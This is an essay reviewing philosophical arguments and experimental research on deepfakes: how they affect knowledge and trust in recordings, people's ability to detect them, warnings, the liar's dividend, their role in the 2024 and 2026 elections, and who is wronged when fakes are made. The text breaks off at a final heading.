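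Matthews starts with a well-known puzzle in which Henry drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. Henry happens to look at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could so easily have looked at a fake. Matthews examines Duncan Pritchard's theory that knowledge has to be safe. A belief is safe only if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way.

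In Matthews's version, Derek, a radiologist, is checking a batch of scans for lung cancer. Unknown to him, a hacker has added deepfake tumours to all the scans but one. Derek happens to look at the genuine scan and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour, but, like Henry, he seems not to know this. The example draws on a real study, in which radiologists failed to spot faked tumours 90% of the time and still misdiagnosed 60% of the doctored scans after learning about the fakes.

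Matthews then supposes that only one scan in the batch is fake. Derek is now very likely to be right, but Pritchard measures safety by how little would have to be different for the person to be wrong, rather than by probability. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to win. Similarly, Derek would only have had to pick up a different file to be wrong. Matthews concludes that Derek still lacks knowledge. He thinks people who watch videos online are increasingly in the same position, because they could easily have clicked on a deepfake. *Real Fakes*, by the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, also argues that fakes can deprive people of knowledge without giving them a false belief.

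This would be a serious injury to people whom no fake has ever deceived, but it would not be new, because a person looking through a newspaper in 1900 could easily have come across a faked picture too. If a single deepfake is enough to make true beliefs about videos unsafe, a few skilled retouchers should have been enough to do the same for photographs. The standard therefore seems too strict. Matthews himself notes that John Greco's rival theory is more lenient. It requires only that a person's abilities almost always lead to the truth in their surroundings, so the radiologist with one fake in the batch has knowledge, while the one surrounded by fakes does not. On that view, the number of fakes matters again, as it does for Fallis.

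### Trusting a practice

Habgood-Coote thinks Rini has misdescribed what people relied on before deepfakes. Rini contrasts finding something out for oneself, such as by looking, with relying on another person, such as by taking their word. She thinks watching a video used to be like looking and may become like taking someone's word. Habgood-Coote replies that people can also rely on a whole group who follow shared rules.

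He takes this idea partly from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who asked why digital editing had not destroyed trust in news photographs. Editing a photograph is easy, and news organisations stopped using film long ago. Lopes thinks people can still trust news photographs because, where knowledge is the aim, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished".

The rest of the idea comes from Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments. When a nurse reads a thermometer, she doesn't take anybody's word for the temperature. But she does rely on the people who designed, built and maintained the thermometer, even though she couldn't name any of them, because the reading is only as good as their work. Goldberg calls this diffuse reliance. People rely on one another in a similar way when they reason that a rumour must be false because they would have heard about it on the news if it were true.

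Habgood-Coote argues that if videos are like thermometer readings, their reliability depends on how well people follow the rules for making, editing and sharing them. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, but so do videos that people slow down, cut misleadingly or post with a false caption, and there were plenty of those before 2017. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice worse, but video was never as reliable as eyesight.

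Rini's defenders could accept all this and say that deepfakes break the rules so badly that the practice collapses. Habgood-Coote replies that nineteenth-century printers habitually altered news pictures by hand, and that the composite scenes of the Paris Commune and the *Evening Graphic* belong to the same history. If widespread faking were enough to make recordings useless as a source of knowledge, a great many old photographs would be useless too. He adds that photographs could misrepresent people even when nobody was faking. Until the 1980s, manufacturers calibrated colour film for white skin, so darker faces often disappeared into shadow.

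This is less decisive than it looks, because someone could accept that readers in 1900 learned little from newspaper pictures and say that deepfakes may put today's viewers in the same position. They would not have to be sceptical about photographs in general, since on Habgood-Coote's view a picture's value depends on the rules in force when it was made. His history shows that people recovered from such a period once. But they recovered when a small profession adopted rules and enforced them against members who had careers to lose, whereas an anonymous person with a video generator has no editor who could fire them.

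His argument that deepfakes are a social problem also relies on the limits of the technology at the time. He pointed out that most deepfakes looked crude, and that a good one took skill, computing power and a large collection of pictures of the target. Those obstacles have since largely disappeared, but some of his proposals do not depend on them. He suggests making "deepfake" a term of criticism, as journalists once did with "fake", and cites the campaign that Black feminists Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners pretended to be Black.

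### Does checking the source concede the point?

Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions and has no way to check whether the events on the screens are happening. People who watch videos of distant places are in a similar position, since they can rarely go and look. Comparing several videos will not help much if a faker can produce any number of videos that agree.

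René Descartes faced a similar problem about the senses and argued that a perfect God would not let him be systematically deceived. Harris thinks viewers can use a version of this strategy, with trusted sources in place of God. The same video is strong evidence if it comes from a reputable broadcaster and weak evidence if it comes from an unknown account, however realistic it looks. He thinks this was also true before deepfakes, because people could already use lookalikes or lie about where they had filmed something.

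Harris is in effect advising viewers to use a different row of the worked example's table for each source. If 5% of false allegations on anonymous accounts come with a fake video, but only 0.1% of those in a careful newspaper do, a video in the newspaper is still worth believing.

But Rini has an answer, which Habgood-Coote mentions in a note. If viewers have to assess the source before they can believe the video, they are already treating it as testimony, and the change she feared has happened. A video that people believe because of a newspaper's reputation can do little to show that the newspaper deserves that reputation.

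A case that Rini describes shows why this matters. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, but she had recorded the conversation on her phone. When she released the recording, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon had to resign.

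The recording helped because it gave people more reason to believe her than her word alone. It would not have helped if people had believed it only as much as they already trusted her. Harris's advice protects established broadcasters and newspapers well, but it does little for an unknown person with a phone who accuses someone powerful. Rini makes a related point about smartphone videos of police violence against Black Americans, which persuaded people who had refused to believe the victims.

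Harris could reply that such a recording was never enough on its own to prove that Fukuda was speaking, since the reporter might have hired an actor to imitate him. That is true, but hiring a good mimic takes money and contacts, while cloning a voice takes neither. People could safely ignore the possibility of a fake like this in 2018, and it is harder to ignore now. So even if the loss is one of degree, as Habgood-Coote says, some people may lose nearly all the evidence that a recording used to give them.

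This can be exaggerated. Someone in the reporter's position could let others examine her phone and check the time and place of the interview, and neither check requires people to trust her character. Habgood-Coote also suggests that people may never have needed a backstop, because they can check many sources of testimony against one another. On that view, a recording that counted only as testimony would still be worth having. But an accusation about a private conversation is the hardest case for this suggestion, since there may be only two witnesses, and they disagree.

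Harris does not claim that people will choose their sources well. Some viewers decided that the 1969 moon landing was staged in a studio, although widely trusted broadcasters had shown it live. Viewers who trust the wrong source can also overlook obvious signs of faking, which is one reason crude fakes work. Sorell (2022) similarly argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that technical quality is not necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable.

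### Going back to older habits

In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, Matthew Crippen expects the danger to fade as habits change. He defends a version of Walton's idea that photographs let people see what they show, but he attributes this more to culture than to cameras. People have come to use the word "photograph" for pictures of things that really existed. He once showed people two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. They said both paintings showed Jesus, although the two men looked different, but they mostly tried to name the actors in the stills.

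Deepfakes exploit this understanding by looking like photographs. According to Crippen, once people stop assuming that a picture that looks like a photograph shows something real, deepfakes will be much less able to hurt anyone. Things should then return to roughly how they were before photography, though people could still treat some images as truthful records. Police, for example, could still follow leads from security cameras but would need other evidence to support them.

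This is plausible for the harm to targets and to deceived viewers, since a faked video can ruin a politician only if enough people take such videos seriously. But the same change would make genuine videos less convincing. Viewers who dismiss a fake of an official taking a bribe would also dismiss a real one, so Crippen's cure comes close to what Rini fears.

Rini also doubts that people can simply go back to judging public events from eyewitnesses and newspapers alone. Nobody alive has lived without recordings, so nobody has had practice at this. During the change, some people might believe too much and others almost nothing. She also doubts that nineteenth-century habits would work when news crosses the world instantly. These worries hold even if people always trusted recordings too much.

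### What keeps signals honest

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept Fallis's claim that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but deny that the threat is serious. They compare photography with animal signals, which have survived a great deal of cheating. They describe four things that keep such signals mostly honest:

1. Common interest. Nestlings beg when they are hungry, and their parents want to feed hungry chicks, so neither side gains by deceiving the other.
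2. Physical limits. Funnel-web spiders compete for webs by vibrating them, which reveals their weight. A light spider can't easily fake a heavy spider's vibration.
3. Cost. A peacock has to be strong to carry its tail, so a weak one cannot afford the display.
4. Punishment. Rhesus monkeys harass members of the group that find food and fail to call.

Photography has counterparts to all of these. A family and its relatives both want the holiday pictures to be accurate. Automatic cameras leave their users little room to interfere. In 2022 a convincing fake took far more effort than an honest photograph. Photojournalists who cheat lose work, and an Indian couple who faked a picture of themselves on the summit of Everest were banned from the mountain and lost their jobs as police officers, as Crippen recounts.

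They also argue that fakes depend on genuine recordings, much as a harmless milk snake's stripes protect it only while most striped snakes are dangerous enough to avoid. If nobody believed videos, there would be little point in faking them, so the number of fakes should settle at a level where videos are still worth paying attention to.

Even if deepfakes outnumbered honest videos, they add, believing videos might still be worthwhile, because most errors do little harm. Believing a fake video about a cat, for example, does almost none. In the 5% row of the table, believing the video is worthwhile as long as wrongly accepting an allegation is no more than about 1.1 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a true one. That standard is reasonable for a cat video but would be a terrible basis for convicting an official of bribery.

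Their case has weakened since they made it. Generating a video now takes less effort than filming one, so the effort no longer deters fakers. They had already conceded that a signal can lose its power when faking it becomes as easy as producing it honestly. Physical limits have largely gone too, since a generated video does not have to come from a camera. The remaining safeguards are common interest and punishment. Common interest works for family albums and property listings, but hardly at all between political enemies, and punishment works only when someone can identify the faker.

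The argument from dependence also assumes that fakers want people to believe them. Someone who floods a country with contradictory videos, as in Rini's third reason, may want people to stop believing videos altogether. Unlike a milk snake, which gains nothing if predators ignore stripes, he succeeds if the signal collapses, so he has no reason to stop before it does. Authoritarian governments already use text in this way.

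### Who has a complaint?

If recordings did lose some of their value as evidence, millions of people would be a little worse off. But a harm does not always involve a wrong, and it is not obvious who would have been wronged. The target and the deceived audience have separate complaints, which would remain even if people trusted recordings as much as ever.

One answer is that everyone who relies on recordings has a claim on those who make them. Habgood-Coote reports Goldberg's view that people who rely on a practice are entitled to hold its participants to its rules. A hospital that lets its thermometers drift wrongs its patients, even those whose readings happen to be right. Similarly, someone who posts a deceptive deepfake breaks a rule that all viewers depend on. Matthews and Kidd also say that deepfakes put epistemic rights, meaning rights to do with knowledge, at risk.

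The comparison with the hospital is imperfect, because the hospital has agreed to look after its patients, while most people who post videos have agreed to nothing. But the duty not to deceive people doesn't depend on a promise. Someone who presents a video as a real recording invites viewers to rely on the practice, so he can't reasonably refuse to follow its rules. Each viewer therefore has a complaint against the faker, though a very small one. Newspaper readers in the 1920s had the same complaint against the *Graphic*.

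If recordings lose their authority, the people harmed most are those whose word alone counts for little, such as a junior reporter accusing a senior official. They may be harmed even if they have never watched a deepfake and no one who made one had them in mind.

It is harder to blame one faker for this. *Every Well (Source) Can Be Poisoned* compares deepfakes with counterfeit currency. Someone who spends one counterfeit note cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, and also makes money less trustworthy, but by too little for anyone to notice. In the worked example with 450 fakes, adding one more lowers the chance that an allegation with a video is true by about 0.05 percentage points. With only nine fakes, adding one lowers it by about 0.2 points. So each faker does little damage, though one who acts while people still trust recordings does more than one who joins in later.

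However, a faker can do wrong even if his effect is too small to notice. Someone who evades a small amount of tax leaves no other taxpayer measurably poorer, but still takes advantage of people who pay. The maker of a deceptive deepfake likewise depends on other people's honesty, because his video would fool nobody if most videos were not genuine. He wrongs the public by exempting himself from a rule he benefits from, even if people continue to trust recordings. The same is true of someone who retouched a news photograph in 1910.

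It doesn't apply to the maker of an openly labelled parody, who is not passing anything off as a recording. Such a video might still teach people that recordings are easy to fake, as a newspaper article about deepfakes might. If this makes viewers more doubtful, neither the parodist nor the journalist has wronged them, because both have told them something true.

Somebody who floods the public with fakes to destroy its trust is different again, because he intends that harm and produces enough fakes to make a difference. He is to blame for the attempt even if it fails. A person whose single fake causes a famous backstop crisis may also be to blame, if he could have foreseen it.

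A reporter whose genuine recording nobody believes will usually have no single forger to blame. She can blame the official who falsely calls it a deepfake, but his lie is plausible because of thousands of fakes made by strangers, most of whom contributed almost nothing to the disbelief she faces.

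## What do experiments show about belief in fakes and doubt about real recordings?

Rini and Fallis explain how deepfakes could leave a reporter with a genuine recording that nobody believes, but whether they will depends on how people respond to recordings. Researchers have tested these responses by showing people fakes, asking them to pick fakes out, and telling them that genuine footage is fake.

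### Does a faked video convince more people than a faked headline?

Many worries about deepfakes, including Story and Jenkins's, assume that video is more convincing than words. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this assumption in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. With a professional actor and industry partners, they made deepfakes of scandals that had never happened and compared them with the same kind of falsehood in text and audio.

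One experiment tested fake video, audio and text targeting Senator Elizabeth Warren on a representative sample of Americans. The video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog post about the research. The video made people think worse of Warren, but only about as much as the other formats or a real attack advertisement did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

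The fakes worked well, but the video smearing Warren was no more effective than a written headline, which would have cost less to make.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared ordinary political videos with text versions of the same messages. They distinguished whether people believed that an event took place from whether the message changed what they thought or intended to do. People were more likely to believe the event took place when they watched the video, but video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Someone may be surer that a senator made a speech after watching it than after reading it, yet be no more inclined to vote for her.

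In one of the two studies, video made people more likely to believe that an event had happened, but in the other it did not. One possible explanation is that small flaws in the deepfakes of the time cancelled out video's usual advantage. If so, better generators should have restored it.

Some newer evidence suggests that the flaws in deepfakes no longer matter much. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that deepfakes moved opinion as much as genuine videos did in a politically representative sample, and that most people failed to recognise them. But the experiment compared fake video only with real video, so it doesn't show whether video persuades people more than text.

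The few recent studies that compare video with text have not found a general advantage for video. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text, AI-generated images or video. Participants found all the forms equally credible for claims about the disappearance of flight MH370, but not for claims about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, so the effect of the medium may depend on the subject. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text, and a long text with AI-generated pictures. The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effect, but it did not.

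The older result therefore holds up so far, but the evidence is thin. Research also lags behind the technology. One experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) used a deepfake tool that generates faces only 256 pixels square, far below the resolution anyone can now get from a commercial service.

Credibility ratings can also miss part of a video's effect. In an experiment with 802 people, *Beyond Credibility* compared three videos that attributed the same false message to the same politician: a deepfake, a cheap fake, and a genuine video in a false context. People rated the deepfake and the cheap fake as not very credible, yet both left them with a false belief. The deepfake also worsened their view of the politician.

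PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar experiment in the United States and the Netherlands. Most viewers recognized that the videos were fake, probably because the politicians in them said such bizarre things, but the videos still hurt the politicians' reputations. Rini and Cohen supposed that the pig video would have roughly this effect.

Experts still fear video most. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 of them rated the threat from different media on a seven-point scale, and deepfake video averaged 6.19 while text averaged 5.57. For health, however, they put text first. The experts may be thinking of harms that persuasion experiments do not measure, such as humiliation, but their ranking has little support as a prediction of which falsehoods people will believe.

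### Can people tell which videos are fake?

People do not reliably tell deepfakes from real media. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people judged correctly 55.5% of the time. The range of uncertainty (48.9% to 62.1%) includes the 50% they would have got by guessing. They did slightly better with video than with still images. They had only a 39% chance of spotting a deepfake, because they tended to take things for real. Feedback, training and help from AI raised accuracy to about 65%.

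The researchers finished collecting these papers in October 2024. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (2026), Stockner, Convertino and colleagues later combined 36 studies of still faces and got a similar figure. Neither result provides much evidence about the video generators released in 2025.

The largest test of videos from recent AI generators is *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025 the researchers showed 973 Americans 18 short silent videos each, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The videos showed everyday scenes on topics such as health and the environment, and each fake was matched with a real video on the same topic. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips of historical scenes, film and nature, half of them made with Veo 3 and two other systems.

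| Study | What people judged | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *As good as chance* | Audio, images, text and video, up to 2024 | 86,155 | 55.5% |
| Stockner and colleagues | Still faces | 13,197 | 56.1% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Videos, some made with Veo 3 | 87 | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | Videos, some made with Sora 2 or Veo 3 | 973 | 62.5% |

The last column doesn't show that people are getting better, because the tests used different material. Xue and colleagues chose their final videos partly by how difficult they had been in a pilot, and with other clips the figure might have been 55% or 70%.

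The choice of generator matters just as much, and a faker can pick whichever works best. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers labelled real and generated videos of crises as "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source systems, but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. For Seedance 2.0, the figure was 40.7%.

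The same reviewers also called genuine videos "generated" 22.8% of the time. These errors matter more when fakes are rare. Suppose one in twenty of the crisis videos in someone's feed is fake, and she judges as well as the average reviewer. Among 1,000 videos, she will call about 30 of the 50 fakes and about 217 of the 950 genuine ones "generated", so nearly nine in ten of the videos she dismisses will be real. If half the videos were fake, only about a quarter of her dismissals would be mistakes.

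Viewers outside experiments are probably less suspicious than people who know they are being tested, so they will doubt fewer real recordings and miss more fakes. They can't avoid both errors by looking harder, which supports Harris's advice to judge a video by its source.

Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues estimated their own scores accurately on average, expecting to get about 11 of the 18 videos right and doing so. But they also rated themselves above most other Americans, which cannot be true of the average person. Those who were too sure about individual videos were more likely to call videos human-made and more willing to send them to family or friends. The study cannot show that overconfidence made people more willing to share, but a false video spreads further if the people who misjudge it are also the most willing to share it.

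Software is not yet an easy solution. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* compares 200 people with 95 automatic detectors. On videos of everyday activities filmed with mobile phones, the people were right 78.4% of the time and the detectors only 53.7%. People missed the high-quality fakes, while the detectors flagged authentic videos. Combining their judgements helped, but few people will gather several opinions before watching a video.

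### Do warnings remove a fake's influence?

The European duty to disclose is meant to help people who cannot spot fakes by telling them when a video is fake. This works only if people then stop relying on the video. In their experiment with the local official's faked confession, Clark and Lewandowsky found that many people who knew the video was fake still relied on it.

The other two experiments also included real videos, so they show how warnings affect judgments of real recordings. In the second, 275 Americans saw either the faked confession, a real version in which an actor spoke the same lines, or a control version with the confession drowned out. Some first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. The specific warning was false for those who saw the real version. The third experiment, with 223 people in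 Britain, used a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
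| Influencer, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the fakes were as convincing as the real recordings. The specific warning considerably reduced the fakes' influence, but about half the viewers still relied on them. In the second experiment, only 10.4% of the control group thought the official guilty based on what they had seen.

The general warning did not make people significantly more likely to think that the video in front of them was fake, but it made them less willing to believe the official's genuine confession. Their average rating of his guilt fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend that nobody use such warnings. A general warning may protect a few people from fakes, but it may also help anyone caught on a real recording to deny it.

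The groups had only 34 to 60 people each, so the individual percentages are rough. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a larger experiment with 1,250 people in Britain, about 250 in each group. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake podcast interview in which a woman claimed to have recognised the driver as a local politician. Those warned that the video was probably a deepfake thought him less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who saw no video.

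People trusted the witness more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The reason may be that British listeners find the flaws in a synthetic voice easier to hear in a familiar accent.

Some of the remaining influence may be reasonable. The warning in this experiment said only that the content was "likely to be false", and a person who thinks there is a small chance that a witness is real should suspect the politician slightly more than before. This reasoning does not apply to participants who said they knew that the official's confession was fake, though some of them may have treated the confession as part of the researchers' story.

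Many of the people who accepted that a video was fake gave something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, as their reason. In the influencer experiment 80% did so, while only 20% mentioned the warning. As generators improve, viewers will find fewer defects that confirm a label, and may be less inclined to believe the label.

Someone who fakes another person's confession and labels it as fake has not lied to viewers, but can foresee that some of them will think worse of that person.

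### The liar's dividend

Warning people that a video is fake also works to some extent when the video is real. A third of those who saw the official's real confession after a false warning no longer judged him guilty based on it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage a guilty person can gain this way the liar's dividend. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, the idea is that increasingly realistic deepfakes make false claims of fakery more believable.

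People made such claims before most of the public had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The same year Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by talking about fake photos he had seen. These cases leave open whether such claims help the people who make them.

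Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how false rebuttals affect responses to real political scandals in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. The scandals involved offensive or embarrassing remarks by four politicians, two from each party. Participants read about the remarks or, in two of the experiments, saw the genuine video. Some then read a false rebuttal that the researchers had written for the politician. One kind of rebuttal said, in effect, that nobody can know what is true any more. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round. The remaining participants saw no rebuttal.

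The table shows how much the rebuttals raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response. Psychologists usually count 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Rebuttal | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

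Lying helped the politician when people read about the scandal. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of readers who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a rebuttal. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. When people watched the scandal on video, the lie failed in three cases out of four.

This is the best experimental support for the view that recordings are special, and it helps explain the results on persuasion. A faked headline about Warren fooled as many people as a faked video, so recordings had no advantage initially, but they did when somebody denied the story. Rini gives recordings the same role when she describes the Watergate tape.

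Schiff and her co-authors acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. People who read about a scandal then saw the politician deny the story, while people who watched it on video saw the politician allege that the video was a deepfake. The deepfake claim is more elaborate and would be harder to believe even if people trusted text and video equally.

The excuse worked against video only once, in November 2022, but it may work more often in future. Only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes by then, down from 22% in early 2021, so the excuse may have become more plausible. But the experiment took place just after an election, when people may have been readier to defend their own side. It also predates the generators that now make video from a typed sentence.

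Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tried again in early 2024. They suspected that the earlier American participants had already seen some of the videos, so they showed 182 people recruited in Germany, most of them students, genuine clips of two little-known American state politicians, Dade Phelan and Robin Comey. Both politicians slurred their words, and participants read an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

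People rated both Phelan and Comey as better leaders after the false claim that the videos were deepfakes than after an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. People were also more inclined to think the videos were manipulated after reading the claim.

This result may not reverse the earlier one, because the two comparisons are different. Apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting to it, so the gap could come as much from the apology's harm as from the lie. The experiment cannot separate the two because it had no group in which the politician gave no response. Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference, and the rest may have come simply from not confessing. The participants were young and had no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics, so they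 had little reason to resist either politician's story.

In one of the American experiments, claiming misinformation won politicians slightly more support than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly more than a plain denial. This suggests that the lie need not mention fakery. If so, much of the liar's dividend is the benefit politicians could already get from lying. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain.

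False claims of fakery did not reduce trust in the media much. In the American research, people who read such a claim trusted the media about as much as people who did not. In the German research, they trusted it about as much as people who read an apology. Only 23% to 33% of participants in the American experiments trusted the media to begin with, so trust had little room to fall. In one experiment, however, trust was lower after a denial than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

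A single lie in a ten-minute survey is a poor test of Rini's prediction, which concerns a long series of public disputes over recordings. The results do show that one false claim that a recording is a deepfake does not by itself make people cynical about everything. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, in which changing the proportion of fakes also had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from false ones. Seeing more fakes may not improve the public's ability to detect them, but it does not obviously reduce it.

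### What happened in elections

People may believe a fake in an experiment without its being able to affect an election. Experimenters make sure that everybody sees the fake, usually once and without distractions. Voters may never see it, or may see it among dozens of other messages about a candidate they already dislike. Sorell argues that the success of political deepfakes depends on good timing and on catching the attention of a scattered online audience, and that they do not override all the other evidence people have.

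The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that people expected the 2024 American presidential election to be the "first AI election". In January of that year, robocalls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won anyway. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 political deepfakes and concluded that fears about them had been overblown, since misleading material made without AI was much more common.

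By the midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using AI-generated material in their own advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 such advertisements, and most carried no notice of where the material came from, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Chris Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that the great majority came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes.

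James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target of deepfakes. The Senate Republicans posted a video on their official account in which an AI-generated Talarico read out old tweets, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Other fakes came from abroad. For weeks, deepfake celebrities told Americans not to vote for Democrats, and two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees attributed an online campaign against candidates to Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

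Talarico won, and Republicans did badly across the country. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements did not sway voters, though Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. This fits what Cavedon-Taylor found in earlier elections, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because a candidate can win and still lose thousands of votes to a fake, and nobody could rerun the Texas election without the videos. The result does rule out the more dramatic predictions, since $137 million should have had more effect if deepfakes could reliably decide elections.

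Evidence on doubt is harder to find, because a voter who wrongly dismisses a genuine video leaves no record. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Josephine Walker (2026) reports experts' fear that voters will start to doubt what is real as well as believe what is fake. This is a forecast, which no survey or vote count from the midterms has yet measured.

The best-known attempt to exploit the liar's dividend came in August 2024, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people, including journalists, had been there, and many had filmed the crowd from different angles.

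## Does making fakes cheap and easy change the wrong, or only its amount?

Campaigns could fill the 2026 midterms with synthetic advertisements because they had become cheap to make. People with private grudges can now afford fakes too, and Rini and Cohen think this is the main reason to worry about deepfakes. They concede that imposter texts, edited videos and forged letters could "in a strictly logical sense" do the same damage to reputations and force the same denials. But they think gaslighting with deepfakes may go further than older forgeries could.

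Rini and Cohen argue that deepfakes are still a distinct problem in practice. To force someone to speak, a person once had to be a good forger, steal a phone or know how to spread a rumour. Now a computer and an internet connection are enough. They worry about jealous colleagues, rejected lovers and bored teenagers, and suspect that the most troubling cases will involve people who know each other. This doesn't settle whether making fakes easier to produce changes what is wrong with them or only makes such wrongs more common.

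### Why ease might matter

Fakes used to be hard to make, which limited who was faked. In 1925 a convincing montage took a darkroom, suitable photographs and a good deal of practice. A tabloid would go to that trouble over a rich man's divorce, but hardly anybody would do it to fake a picture of a classmate. The difficulty protected ordinary people, though nobody had designed it to, and they have now lost that protection.

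The need for skill also protected people because anyone who lacked it had to ask for help. A customer who wanted his neighbour's face put on a nude body had to reveal this to a retoucher, who could refuse or warn the neighbour. He also had to wait, which gave him time to reconsider. These obstacles would not have stopped a determined enemy, but they probably stopped many people whose malice was weak or brief.

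The ease of making deepfakes may also affect people who are never faked. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Anyone with a photograph online is now exposed to strangers in a somewhat similar way. A woman might take down her pictures or avoid annoying a colleague because of what he could do with them. On Pettit's view, she would have lost some freedom even if she never thought about the risk.

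This comparison has two weaknesses. First, anyone with a pen could always write an obscene story about her, so she was never free of such threats. Second, the slave has one master, while she faces many strangers, most of whom will never take an interest in her. It would be odd to say they all dominate her. If she has a complaint before anyone fakes her, it is more likely to be against whoever gave those strangers the power to do so.

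### Why it might not

Suppose two men each make a sexual picture of a female colleague and pass it round the office. One spent forty hours cutting and airbrushing his in 1975, and the other made his in 2026 by typing a sentence. If the pictures are equally convincing, it is hard to think of a complaint the second woman could make that the first could not. None of the accounts of what a fake takes from its target refers to how long the fake took to make. If anything, the first man showed more determination. So easier tools seem to make this wrong easier to commit without making it a new kind of wrong.

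Faking has been easy before. Cardiff University's post on faked photography treats the American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s as the best historical model for the future people fear from deepfakes. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine remarked that "everybody fakes". Readers did not give up on photographs, because photographers argued among themselves and settled on rules. Photoshop caused similar alarm a century later, but newspapers still print photographs.

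However, this history is mostly about public trust. The alarm over newspaper pictures could pass while the women in the *Graphic*'s collages still had good reason to complain. The post also recommends undermining the practical knowledge that people need to make realistic deepfakes. That was sensible in January 2023, when hobbyists still had to learn the craft, but software now does the skilled part, so its users have little knowledge left to undermine.

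The two office pictures seem to show that ease makes no difference to what one maker owes his target, but cheap tools also let many people make fakes of the same person. A man who stares at a stranger on a train is rude. If everyone in the carriage stares at her, she faces something much more frightening, even though each person is only staring. Crowds have always been able to mock people, but before these tools they could not make convincing fake pictures of them on the spot.

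### Grok and the pictures on X

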